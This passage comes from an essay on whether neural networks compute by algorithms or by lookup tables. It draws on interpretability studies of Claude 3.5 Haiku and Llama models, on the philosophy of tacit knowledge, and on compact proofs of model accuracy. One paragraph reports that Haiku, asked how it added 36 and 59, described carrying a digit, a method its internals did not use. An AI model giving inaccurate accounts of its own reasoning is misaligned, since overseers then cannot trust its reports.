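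But passing the test shows only how the system uses the carry, not where the carry came from. A machine could store a table of 10,000 entries, each giving the units digit of the answer, the carry, and the sum of the two tens digits. The machine looks up the entry and adds the carry to the tens. Swapping the carry produces 32, just as in the column adder, although the table has as many entries as a full list of answers. To detect the table, the experimenter would have to swap something earlier, such as the units digits of the inputs.

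*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism. The usual score for interchange interventions is the share of cases in which the final output changes as predicted, so it doesn't directly check that the network's intermediate states match those in the explanation. The paper proposes four conditions. The first two require the value read from the network's state after each step to match the explanation's value, both when the explanation has run from the start and when it has taken only that step from the network's own previous state. The other two require the output to stay the same when the explanation's version replaces the corresponding part of the network, whether that part is everything up to that step or the step alone. Checking the steps separately is not enough because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong for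 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong for half of them.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". They studied features, which are patterns of activation that respond to something recognisable in the input or the upcoming output. To see what a feature responds to, they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

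When a language model adds 36 and 59, two main paths run in parallel. One path estimates the size of the answer, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit exactly, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The paths then combine to give 95.

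This works because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate limits the answer to ten consecutive numbers, the last digit determines it. The method doesn't need a carry, but when the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. So its description was no better evidence of its method than its answer was.

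The feature for 6 and 9 easily meets the reuse criterion, although the researchers call such features "lookup table" features because the model seems to have memorised the sums of single digits. It responds to the two digits in either order, and 200 of the 10,000 sums have one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. It is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, the model had to predict the minute at which a period would end. The period began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it had to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

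The model can also use a sum without stating it. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9 by default. But other features, which respond to the form of the expression, indicate that another step follows, and the model then uses the 9 in the multiplication that gives 27.

A small table can therefore be part of an algorithm. The 10 × 10 table in Levesque's Book B works this way, as does the method that counts the ones in a binary number eight digits at a time. Palumbo and colleagues found a similar case in a small transformer they trained to decide whether a logical formula with five yes-or-no variables could be true. Its early layers parse the formula, and its last layers try different settings of the variables. There are only 32 settings, the same for every formula. So finding a table inside a system doesn't show that the whole system is a table. It matters more what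 the table's entries are for and how many inputs use each one.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had found a less orderly mechanism a few months earlier. They studied four language models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has about eight billion parameters and reads numbers up to 1,000 as single tokens. About 200 neurons in each of its middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there, could account for most of its arithmetic. Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, or when the answer has a particular remainder. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest.

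The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of rule like these. When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. It fell less on other sums. The sums that the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons raised the correct answer's score less. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization" but a "bag of heuristics".

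By the criterion of reuse, such a bag is much closer to an algorithm than to a table. With numbers from 0 to 1,000, about 26,000 subtractions have an answer between 150 and 180, and the same neuron is used for all of them. The rules also combine much as they do in the rotation network, which scores each answer by adding up rough evidence from five frequencies and gets every sum right. Nikankin and colleagues seem to use "algorithm" more strictly, to mean a single coherent procedure that works for every input, like the column method. In that sense their conclusion may well be right, since Llama 3 8B does make mistakes. But a method can be unreliable and still share nearly all its work across inputs.

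Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that the heuristics are more organised than they look. They searched Llama 3 8B and other models for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one position, such as the units, and then swapped the activity of only those neurons between two sums. For example, if the units neurons are swapped between 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773, the first answer should become 573. A heuristic for answers that leave 4 when divided by 5 would belong to the units, because these answers end in 4 or 9, while a heuristic for answers between 200 and 290 would belong mainly to the hundreds. Baeumel and colleagues examined some of the neurons most sensitive to each position and found that many fitted this pattern, though they describe this part of the study as small and qualitative.

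In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units neurons changed the answer to the predicted one in 51% of additions, compared with 33% for the tens neurons and 68.5% for the hundreds. Swapping the units neurons lowered the probability of the original answer by about 79 percentage points on average, but only 31 of those points went to the predicted answer. Another 18 went to other mixtures of the two sums' digits, so about 30 must have gone to numbers that weren't such mixtures. Each group contained about 60% of a layer's neurons on average, so each swap changed much of the layer at once. These results are hard to reconcile with a table, which wouldn't be expected to answer 573, but they don't show three cleanly separate mechanisms either.

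### Looking for the carry

Baeumel and colleagues avoided carries in their main experiments and tested them separately. For the sum 347 + 231, they replaced the activations of the units neurons with those from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If these neurons pass on the carry, the answer should be 582, and if they supply only the last digit, it should be 572. The probability of answers like 572 rose much more than that of answers like 582. So these neurons mostly don't pass on the carry, and the model must handle it elsewhere or avoid needing it.

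Such models do contain information about carries. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports on probes, simple classifiers trained to read a fact from a network's internal state. For three-digit sums, the probes' accuracy at detecting carries began to rise at around layer 14 and was close to 100% by layer 19, compared with 50% for guessing. But a probe shows only that someone could work out the carry from the internal state. Anyone who knows that 47 + 38 is 85 can also work out that there was a carry, because 7 + 8 can't end in 5 without one, whatever method produced the 85.

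Mueller and colleagues tested whether models use the carry, by running the interchange intervention on sums that the models got right. They tried several ways of choosing what to swap. One of them, distributed alignment search, learns a small set of directions in the activations, chosen so that swapping the components along them changes the output as predicted. At the best layer, it gave the predicted answer for 65% of pairs in Llama 3.1 8B. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B it reached 35%, and two other methods reached 44%. The same search did better on a different task, reaching 84% in Llama 3.1 8B for the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. (A later section takes up how much freedom such a search has.)

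A failed interchange test is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the search may have missed the carry or the model may not use one. The method that Anthropic's researchers found in Haiku has no carry to swap but reuses intermediate results throughout. These scores are therefore evidence against the school method, but not for a lookup table.

### Months, weekdays and hours

The strongest evidence of reuse comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same Llama model on questions such as "what month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary sums. To answer the August question, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then turns 14 into February. It does not move six steps round a circle of twelve, like the networks that learn modular addition, even though earlier research had found that language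 models arrange the months in a circle.

To show this, Feucht and colleagues swapped internal states between different kinds of question. When they put the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as often as it answers ordinary questions about months correctly. When they put the state from the question about August into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. It gave the predicted number in more than 60% of cases and never named a month. These swaps also distinguished sums that give the same month, such as 9 and 21 for September.

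They counted answers that were too large by exactly 100, such as 114 instead of 14, as successes. This error makes sense because, as Feucht and colleagues found, the model places numbers on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps. All these periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall at the same place on every circle.

Most of the adding happens in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer. Feucht and colleagues found that disabling these neurons cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the others in the layer cut it only to 86%. The neurons form groups, one for each period, and the outputs within a group add up to an arrow that points to the sum's place on the circle for that period. Two neurons track only whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model becomes less confident in the right answer and more likely to give a neighbouring number.

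Individually, many of these neurons would look like the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe. Together they perform something much like the rotation method, but in base ten. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit of the sum without a carry, and the larger circles help determine how large the sum is. This resembles the two paths in Haiku, and it may explain why Mueller and colleagues had limited success finding a carry in this model.

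The sum also meets the stricter test, which counts entries. Feucht and colleagues asked about 12 starting months and up to 24 months ahead, 288 questions in all, but the sums run only from 2 to 36, so a table that turns them into months needs 35 entries. They didn't investigate how the model does this conversion, so it could well use a small table. Their conclusions are also limited to one model and to questions that involve adding.

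Reuse can also show which step of a computation failed. With longer intervals, as in "twenty months after October", the model often gives the wrong month. But when Feucht and colleagues moved the state from such failed questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the correct total in 63% of cases. In these cases the model had added correctly and made its mistake in turning the total into a month.

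### Shared weights and separate copies

Every input to a network passes through the same weights, even if the network has stored each answer separately. So it isn't enough to find that the same part of a network is active, or important, for many inputs to show that the network reuses intermediate results.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) shows how easily this can mislead. The researchers trained two copies of a small language model to turn English requests into database queries. One copy saw the schema, which lists the names used in the database. The other had to guess the names from patterns in the training examples, but still got 93.5% of them right in new queries. To distinguish the copies, the researchers changed one word in the schema and checked whether the model's preferred answer shifted, whether restoring the original internal state at that word in a single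 layer undid most of the shift, and whether the same layer worked for different examples. They treat the last as a sign of a reusable mechanism.

The copy trained with schemas passed for 76 of 100 examples, and the copy that never saw a schema in training passed for 59. The gap is in the right direction, but 59 is high, I think because the test is too easy to pass. Restoring the internal state at a word in the earliest layers is almost the same as restoring the word itself, so any model that responds to the word should pass. In the copy trained with schemas, 89% of the passes came from the first three layers. Swapping the carry is a harder test, because the predicted answer is not the answer to either of the original sums.

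A network that has memorised random answers can also contain neurons that respond to half of all inputs, and its later layers treat each neuron's output the same way, whichever input produced it. Such a network meets the literal criterion, but for almost any set of random answers it fails the stricter one, because no way of dividing the work into steps can make the steps together much smaller than the table, by the counting argument in the section on size.

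A calculation can also fail the criterion. Programmers sometimes unroll a loop by writing out every repetition separately instead of repeating one piece of code. The adder circuit that Choi discusses is unrolled, so its columns share nothing, although each column's circuit is still used for every sum. Similarly, each layer of a transformer usually has its own weights, so a model that needs the same step in both early and late layers has to learn it twice.

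Complete unrolling removes reuse altogether. Suppose a machine has 10,000 small adding circuits, one for each pair of two-digit numbers, and a switch that turns on the right one. Each circuit adds by columns, and if someone swaps the carry of 1 for a 0 in the circuit for 17 + 25, it answers 32. The machine therefore passes the interchange test. Yet each circuit handles only one input, and replacing every circuit with a stored answer would make the machine smaller without changing its answers. By the working definition the machine isn't an algorithm, although it seems odd to deny that it adds. If one of its circuits breaks, only one sum goes wrong, unlike in an ordinary adder.

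## Shared subroutines: the hundred-sentence language and its tests

A subroutine is one mechanism that a system applies to different arguments. For example, a column adder may apply a single digit-adding procedure to every column, so a fault in that procedure affects every column. Sharing an operation is different from sharing a value, as the inputs that produce a carry do. Levesque's Book B relies on a subroutine, since the reader uses the same small table for every pair of digits.

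A system can share values without sharing operations. Choi's unrolled adder, for example, passes a carry from column to column but has no subroutine.

The way faults spread is therefore a clue to whether a system has subroutines. In the 1980s, philosophers of language worked out how far to trust this clue for speakers rather than machines.

### A language with a hundred sentences

Many philosophers at the time wanted to write theories of meaning, which are finite sets of axioms about the words of a language from which the meaning of every sentence follows. They hoped such a theory would help to explain how people with limited abilities can understand sentences they have never heard. But different sets of axioms can imply exactly the same sentence meanings. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) traces this worry to W. V. Quine, who raised it in 1970 against Noam Chomsky's view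 that speakers follow grammatical rules they can't state. Quine asked how anyone could tell which of many adequate sets of rules such a speaker is using.

Gareth Evans reduced the problem to a tiny language in *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge* (1981, reprinted 2010). It has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). A sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. If a stands for John and F means "bald", then Fa means that John is bald. Because this language has a finite domain, a list of what each sentence means is a serious rival to a theory based on words, whereas nobody could list the meanings of all the sentences of English.

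Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, counts the axioms in each theory. The list has 100, such as "Fa is true if and only if John is bald". The word-based theory has 21. Ten each give what one name stands for, ten each give what an object must be like for one predicate to apply to it, and the last is a rule of combination, by which a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to the object its name stands for.

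*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post about the debate, describes a third theory. It has 20 axioms and no separate rule of combination, because each predicate's axiom specifies how that predicate combines with names. Under the axiom for F, a sentence joining F to any name is true if and only if whatever the name stands for is bald.

| Theory | Axioms | Sentences lost with one axiom |
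|---|---|---|
| List of sentences | 100 | 1 |
| Words and a rule of combination | 21 | 10 for a name or predicate, 100 for the rule |
| Words only, with the rule inside the predicates | 20 | 10 |

All three theories give the same 100 meanings, so a speaker's answers about what sentences mean can't show which theory describes her.

### Twenty states or a hundred

Evans did not think that speakers believe the axioms, even unconsciously. Wright explains why by comparing a person with a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill. Someone who believes that a substance is poisonous can use the belief in many ways, such as keeping the substance away from her family or taking small doses to build up resistance. The rat only avoids the food, so calling its state a belief adds nothing to saying that it is disposed to avoid the food. Evans thought a speaker's state was like the rat's, since a speaker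 uses the axioms only to speak and understand the language. He described this state as "inferentially insulated from the rest of the subject's thoughts" and called it tacit knowledge.

He defined tacit knowledge as a disposition. A speaker tacitly knows that a stands for John if, when she hears a joined to any predicate whose condition she tacitly knows, she is disposed to judge the sentence true if and only if John meets that condition. The definition for predicates is the same with the roles exchanged.

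But these are dispositions to make judgements about whole sentences, which the list already describes. Evans therefore used "disposition" in a strong sense, to mean an underlying state that causes the judgements. The list implies that the speaker has 100 such states, one for each sentence. The word-based theory implies 20, one for each word. Two of these states explain how she understands any one sentence, and each state contributes to ten sentences. On this view, the state for a is a subroutine in the sense used here, one mechanism that works with any of the ten predicates.

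### Learning and loss

Evans suggested two kinds of observation that could favour 20 states over 100. One is how speakers learn. Suppose a learner hears ten sentences that together contain all ten names and all ten predicates. If she then understands the other 90 sentences, she can't just have been storing meanings sentence by sentence. This test, like a test on pairs left out of a network's training, stops working once she has heard all 100 sentences.

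The other observation is how speakers lose the language through forgetfulness, illness or injury. If a speaker with the list loses the entry for Fa, she still understands Fb and Ga. If a speaker with a state for each word loses the one for a, she loses all ten sentences that contain a. If she loses the states for both a and F, she loses 19 sentences rather than 20, because Fa contains both.

Now suppose that a speaker loses exactly ten sentences and all ten contain the word a. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten sentences out of 100, and in only 20 of them do all ten share a word. If the sentences were stored in a list whose entries fail independently, the chance of losing ten that share a word would therefore be about 1 in 870 billion. The loss test also works on a speaker who has already heard every sentence, so it is more useful than the learning test in that case.

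The two tests can give different results. A speaker might learn the words, work out all 100 sentences, memorise them and then forget what the words contributed. She would pass the learning test, but from then on she would look sentences up, and the abilities she lost after an injury would show this.

Evans thought that a full account of the speaker's nervous system would settle the matter. Wright disagrees because he thinks we would choose between accounts of the nervous system partly by how well they fit the evidence of learning and loss.

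### A list that fails in rows

The figure of 1 in 870 billion holds only if the entries fail independently, and neighbouring entries often fail together. If someone tears row 100 off a sheet listing the sums modulo 113, the sheet loses all 113 sums whose first number is 100, but it is still a lookup table.

Discussing a similar case in 1987, Martin Davies held that the causal structure inside the speaker must mirror the derivations in the theory. If the meanings of ten sentences all follow from the axiom for a, then one state must help to cause the speaker's understanding of all ten. He then imagined a speaker who seems to meet this condition but shouldn't count as doing so. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* describes this speaker as having the list, with the 100 meanings stored in a 10 × 10 block of memory cells. Two types of nutrient feed the cells, and the speaker loses a sentence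 if its cell loses either type. If one type flows along the rows and the other down the columns, a single blockage removes every sentence with a particular name or predicate, exactly as if the speaker had lost an axiom.

Davies traced the problem to the supply lines, which would feed a cell in the same way whatever information it contained. He therefore added a test of revision. Suppose a speaker hears Fa in circumstances that make it clear that a now stands for Mary. If she has a single state for a, changing it will lead her to take Ga and Ha to be about Mary too. If she has the list, she changes only the entry for Fa. The supply lines make no difference here, because they can destroy the contents of a cell but can't correct them.

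Davies also separated the theory with 21 axioms from the one with 20 by asking how a speaker would adjust if the language changed. Suppose people start using all hundred sentences to talk about the past, so that Fa means John was bald. A speaker with a separate rule of combination can change just that rule, while a speaker without it has to change all ten predicates. A speaker who hears the new use with two or three predicates and immediately extends it to the others probably has the separate rule. This isn't conclusive, since she might lack the rule and just guess that the other predicates have changed as well.

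The blog post asks why there could not be a story like the one about nutrients for revision. In one such story, the list comes with a mechanism that rewrites the other nine entries containing a whenever one of them changes. The speaker passes the revision test, yet she still understands each sentence by reading a single entry. However, the mechanism can rewrite the nine entries correctly only by replacing what a contributed to each of them, which is the job of the axiom for a. So the subroutine exists, but it runs when the list changes and not when the speaker listens. Tests of learning and revision can both mislead in this way, because they examine the process that fills in the answers rather than the one that retrieves them.

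The post concludes that tacit knowledge isn't knowledge, because speakers don't grasp the axioms and can't offer them as reasons. That may be right, but it doesn't affect whether the speaker has 20 states or 100.

### Wright's objections

Wright accepts that patterns of learning and loss would be highly significant, but he doubts that they support a theory about the meanings of words. If a speaker loses sentences in groups of ten, we could keep the list and add a causal claim, such as that a single state of the nervous system is involved in understanding every sentence that contains a. The expanded list would predict the same losses without any axioms about what a means. According to the blog post, Alexander Miller replied that a theory judged by whether it yields the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms mention.

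This dispute matters for the philosophy of language, but much less for distinguishing lists from subroutines. Wright's expanded list has the same shared states as the word-based theory, so anyone who adopts it gives up the idea of 100 independent entries.

Wright also asks why a theory with 21 axioms should correspond to only 20 states. By Evans's definitions, a speaker who has the states for a and F already understands Fa, so the rule of combination adds nothing. But without that rule, the 21-axiom theory doesn't yield any sentence's meaning. Evans's 20 states seem to fit the 20-axiom theory better. Davies's revision test at least indicates what would count as evidence for a twenty-first state.

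Another complaint is that Evans's definitions are circular, because he explains tacit knowledge of names in terms of tacit knowledge of predicates, and the reverse. Wright concedes that our ordinary idea of understanding a word is circular in the same way. He still wants a description of a disposition to specify independently the circumstances in which it will show itself. This is a fair demand on a definition, but it is less of a problem for the loss test, since an observer can see which sentences a speaker loses together without defining any of the states.

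Wright's own proposal compares speakers to homing pigeons. To understand how pigeons find their way, he suggests, we should first write a program that would turn what a pigeon can sense into a direction to fly, and then find out whether pigeons embody it. The program can be written from an armchair, and a theory of meaning would play the same role for speakers as the program does for pigeons. Wright sees no reason why each axiom should correspond to exactly one state of the nervous system.

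If he is right, the loss test can miss axioms that are at work, because there may be no injury that removes one of them cleanly. This is a realistic worry about neural networks, where training can spread one mechanism over many weights that also do other things. But his proposal doesn't replace the tests. Two programs could send the pigeon in the same directions, and we would still have to examine its learning, its injuries or its nervous system to find out which one it embodies.

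### Damaging a network

Ablation is a loss test in which the experimenter chooses what to remove. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from their network, it failed on sums of every kind, much as a speaker who lost the rule of combination would fail on sentences of every kind. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled one type of neuron in Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell mainly on the sums that the neurons' rule covered, which is more like losing a word. In the lookup-table network for addition modulo 113, removing a neuron makes the network fail on one sum.

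However, the same lookup-table network can also lose answers in groups. If the experimenter disables the input place for the number 100, the neuron that should fire for 100 + 50 receives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the same happens for the other 112 sums that begin with 100. If the experimenter disables the output for 37, the network loses the answers to the 113 sums that come to 37. A speaker with the list would likewise lose ten sentences if she could no longer recognise the word a by ear. So an ablation is informative about subroutines only if it hits the part of the system between reading the input and writing the answer. That part is easy to find in a hand-built network but much harder to find in a trained one.

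### Editing a fact

In 1990 Davies generalised his condition to neural networks, asking whether inputs with something in common also share a causal explanation, meaning one mechanism that takes all of them to their outputs. Budding applies this question to language models, using the example of a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". If one mechanism handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, altering it will change all those answers, but if the network has memorised each sentence separately, altering one leaves the others unchanged.

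Davies thought that the usual kind of network would fail because it represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no fixed feature of the input could activate the common mechanism. Budding replies that language models represent related inputs by similar lists of numbers, and that this similarity may be enough to activate it.

Her evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited facts in the language model GPT-J in 2022. To find where the model stored a fact, they corrupted its activations so that it gave a wrong answer, then restored them piece by piece until the right answer came back. This pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the network. They then changed the weights in one such layer to give the Eiffel Tower a new location. When they changed it to Berlin, the model described walking past the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. The edits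 usually carried over to other wordings and mostly did not change unrelated facts.

This is a revision test, and GPT-J passes it fairly well. Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary. In a replication, Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits to other layers worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in the layer Meng and colleagues edited. The network may store several versions of the same fact in different layers.

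Davies's condition is always relative to some group of inputs, which further limits what the result means. GPT-J may use one mechanism for all the sentences about where the Eiffel Tower is and still have a separate entry for each landmark. It would then be a table of facts that a user can consult in many different wordings. No rule can work out a building's city from its name, so any system would probably have to store a separate entry for each building. Evans's word-based theory contains the same kind of table, because only convention connects a with John. It differs from the list in needing fewer entries and having a rule for combining them.

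### One adder or two

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) tests whether networks reuse a whole operation by training them to do two additions modulo 100. The network receives four numbers and outputs a + b and c + d, with separate input and output places for the two sums. One adder would be enough if the network could use it twice.

Csordás and colleagues first trained a network on the whole task and froze its weights. They then gave every weight a switch and trained only the switches on examples of a + b, with a penalty for each switch left on. The weights whose switches stay on form a subnetwork that can do a + b. Each switch can only keep or remove a weight, because scaling the weights could change what the network computes. The switches are on weights rather than neurons because two computations can pass through the same neuron and still use different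 weights.

They found very little overlap between the subnetworks for the two sums. The clearest evidence comes from deleting all the weights in one subnetwork and testing what remains:

| Network | Weights deleted | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | subnetwork for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feed-forward | subnetwork for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| Recurrent | subnetwork for a + b | 2% | 100% |
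| Recurrent | subnetwork for c + d | 99% | 2% |

The intact networks got 100% on both sums, where guessing would give 1%. So each network had learned addition twice, once for each pair.

A feed-forward network uses each weight once per pass, so a single adder can't compute both a + b and c + d in the same pass. Csordás and colleagues therefore gave the feed-forward network one pair at a time and set the inputs for the other pair to zero. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step, so it could compute the two sums in turn with one adder, but it didn't do so even when the researchers presented the pairs one after the other.

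In a companion experiment, a network received two numbers and an instruction to add or multiply them, so both operations used the same input and output places. The subnetworks for addition and multiplication shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When the researchers kept only the addition weights of the feed-forward network, it tended to add even when told to multiply. Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks share weights mainly because computations use the same inputs and outputs, not because the computations are alike.

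They suggest that the difficulty is routing. To use one adder for both sums, the network has to move c and d unchanged to where a and b normally arrive, then send the result to a different output. But the weights that move a number also transform it. Another of their experiments supports this idea. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then on further versions of the task, each with the pixels rearranged in its own fixed way. A new first layer could undo the rearrangement, so the later layers would work as before. Although they supplied a fresh first layer every time, the network mostly used new weights in the later layers until it ran out of them. It shared much more when they set the switches at the start to favour weights already in use.

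More recent work on language models has found operations that do serve several purposes, such as the adding neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified in a Llama model and the feature for 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A likely reason is that a transformer's design handles some of the routing, since it applies the same weights at every position in a text and attention can move information between positions.

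### Copies are not entries

A transformer still can't use one layer twice in a row. Suppose it computes a + b + c modulo 113 by adding a and b, then adding c. The second addition needs the result of the first, so it must happen in a later layer. Training would have to produce two adders, so a search for a single shared one would find nothing.

This would not make the network a table. Even if each adder were itself a table of 12,769 sums, the two would have 25,538 entries between them, whereas a table for the whole task would need 113³ = 1,442,897. Errors would also spread differently. A wrong entry in the complete table spoils one answer, but a wrong entry for 100 + 50 in the first adder spoils 113, one for each value of c. A wrong entry for 37 + 5 in the second adder also spoils 113, one for each pair of numbers that sums to 37.

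So the two adders that Csordás and colleagues found are weak evidence that their networks looked up answers, and they are not evidence against it either. The switches would pick out a table of the 10,000 possible sums a + b just as readily as a mechanism that calculates them. In the recurrent network that received all four numbers together, the experiment rules out a single table indexed by all four, which would have 100 million entries, because with such a table, deleting the weights for a + b would have destroyed c + d too.

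### "Jump twice"

Another experiment by Csordás and colleagues comes close to Evans's question. It uses SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a network has to translate into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. They trained a recurrent network and a transformer on a random sample of all the commands, to make sure each could do the full task. Then they trained switches on a smaller set in which "jump" appeared only alone, while other verbs appeared in combinations. This set contained every rule of combination, so one might expect a network with one state for "jump" and one for "twice" to keep both states.

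With the remaining weights, the networks did much worse on commands that combined "jump" with other words. In the recurrent network's last layer, the switches had removed almost half of the weights leading to the output JUMP. Csordás and colleagues infer that the network had used these weights to recognise particular combinations, as a speaker with a list would, instead of applying a general rule to the word.

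This is suggestive, but a network with a general rule could fail in the same way. It would still need some connection between "jump" and its rule for "twice". The smaller set never uses that connection, so the penalty on switches would tend to remove it. The researchers found something similar in image classifiers when they trained the switches without pictures of airplanes. The network lost much of its ability to recognise airplanes and often took them for birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Any classifier needs some weights that it uses only for airplanes.

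A fairer test would train the switches on some combinations of "jump" and try the network on others. Csordás and colleagues ran a test closer to this with school mathematics, including differentiation, sorting and linear equations. They trained the switches on easy problems and tested the remaining weights on hard problems of the same type. Accuracy fell consistently, so the hard problems depended on weights that the easy ones didn't need. The network may have learned separate patterns for separate problems, but harder problems may also need extra steps, and a network that can't repeat a layer needs extra weights to perform them.

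## Whether the structure found makes the network cheaper to check than enumeration

Anyone who knows how a system works should be able to check its answers with less effort than trying every input. A person checking the sheet for addition modulo 113 has to read all 12,769 entries, because any entry they skip could be wrong. If they read half and find no mistakes, they can guarantee only that the sheet is at least 50% accurate. For the machine that adds and then subtracts 113 if necessary, they can inspect its adder, note that no total exceeds 224, and conclude that every answer is right.

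*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a measurement for neural networks. A compact proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network and takes much less computation than running the network on every input.

### How the proofs work

Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that, for any weights, the calculation gives a number no higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the calculation on one network's weights then gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that network, such as 0.95. The argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They measure the bound's tightness by dividing the guaranteed accuracy by the true accuracy.

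Running the network on every input gives a tightness of 1 but takes the most computation. We know without any computation that accuracy is at least 0, but researchers call a bound at or near 0 vacuous. An explanation of the network is useful if it leads to a proof that is much shorter than enumeration and still gives a fairly tight bound.

No explanation covers every detail of a trained network, so the proof also has to account for the unexplained part. In a pessimal ablation, researchers assume that this part does as much damage as it could, whereas in an ordinary ablation they remove it. Suppose the explained parts give the right answer a lead of 5 over every other answer. If the rest can reduce a lead by at most 2, the network must be right. If the researchers can show only that the rest reduces a lead by at most 6, they have to count the input as a mistake, even if the network gets it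 right.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, a task with 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each network had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The networks started from different random weights and each trained on 384,000 random lists. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

These networks are too small to hold a plain table. Each has about 8,300 weights, or 266,000 bits, while a table of the 16.8 million answers would take about 100 million bits. They must therefore use some other mechanism, and the proofs measured how well the researchers understood it.

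The network attends more to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4. It then copies the numbers into the logits in proportion to their attention. In the list 12, 50, 7, 49, the number 50 gets about 77% of the attention and 49 gets nearly all the rest, so 50 gets the largest logit. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The copying is unreliable for roughly the seven smallest numbers, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 1 list in 7,000.

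Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of this explanation. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks, with operations and unexplained dimensions rounded to powers of 2:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
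| Sub-cubic, without a better way of adding worst cases | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention averages over the numbers in the list. If the network is right when all the attention outside the largest and last numbers goes to a single other value, it is also right for mixtures of such values. To cover 12, 50, 7, 49, for example, it is enough to check lists like 12, 50, 12, 49 and 7, 50, 7, 49. The calculation therefore covers at most 64^3 = 262,144 combinations of three numbers, assuming the least favourable order for each. It takes about four million times fewer operations than running every list. Much of the saving comes from computing each number's effect on attention and on the logits once and reusing the results.

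The sub-cubic proof also uses the finding that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on the last number in the list. It uses a single worst case for all the numbers well below the largest one, rather than checking each. It takes separate worst cases for the copying and for the last number's direct influence on the answer, so the calculation runs over pairs of numbers. The resulting bound is looser, partly because the proof may count a list as a mistake when its two largest numbers are close together.

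The last column of the table counts each proof's unexplained dimensions, which are the values that the researchers have to read off the network without explaining them. Running the network on every list leaves 64 logits for each of 2^24 lists, or 2^30 values. The cubic proof leaves three tables of 64 × 64 values and two of 4 × 64, which makes 12,800, or about 2^14. For addition modulo 113, enumeration would leave the same 1,442,897 logits that a table copying the network would store. The measure assumes that the explanation is correct, so a false explanation could also leave few dimensions, and only the bound can show that something is wrong with it.

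### What a looser bound means

Two of the sub-cubic proofs in the table differ only in how they combine worst cases. Suppose one part of the network adds 10 to the right answer's lead when the largest number is odd and 0 when it is even, and another part does the reverse. The lead is always 10, but adding each part's separate worst case gives 0, as if the largest number could be odd and even at once. To avoid this, Gross and colleagues move the average effect of the number both parts depend on from one part to the other before taking worst cases. This raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation, for the same networks and the same explanation of them.

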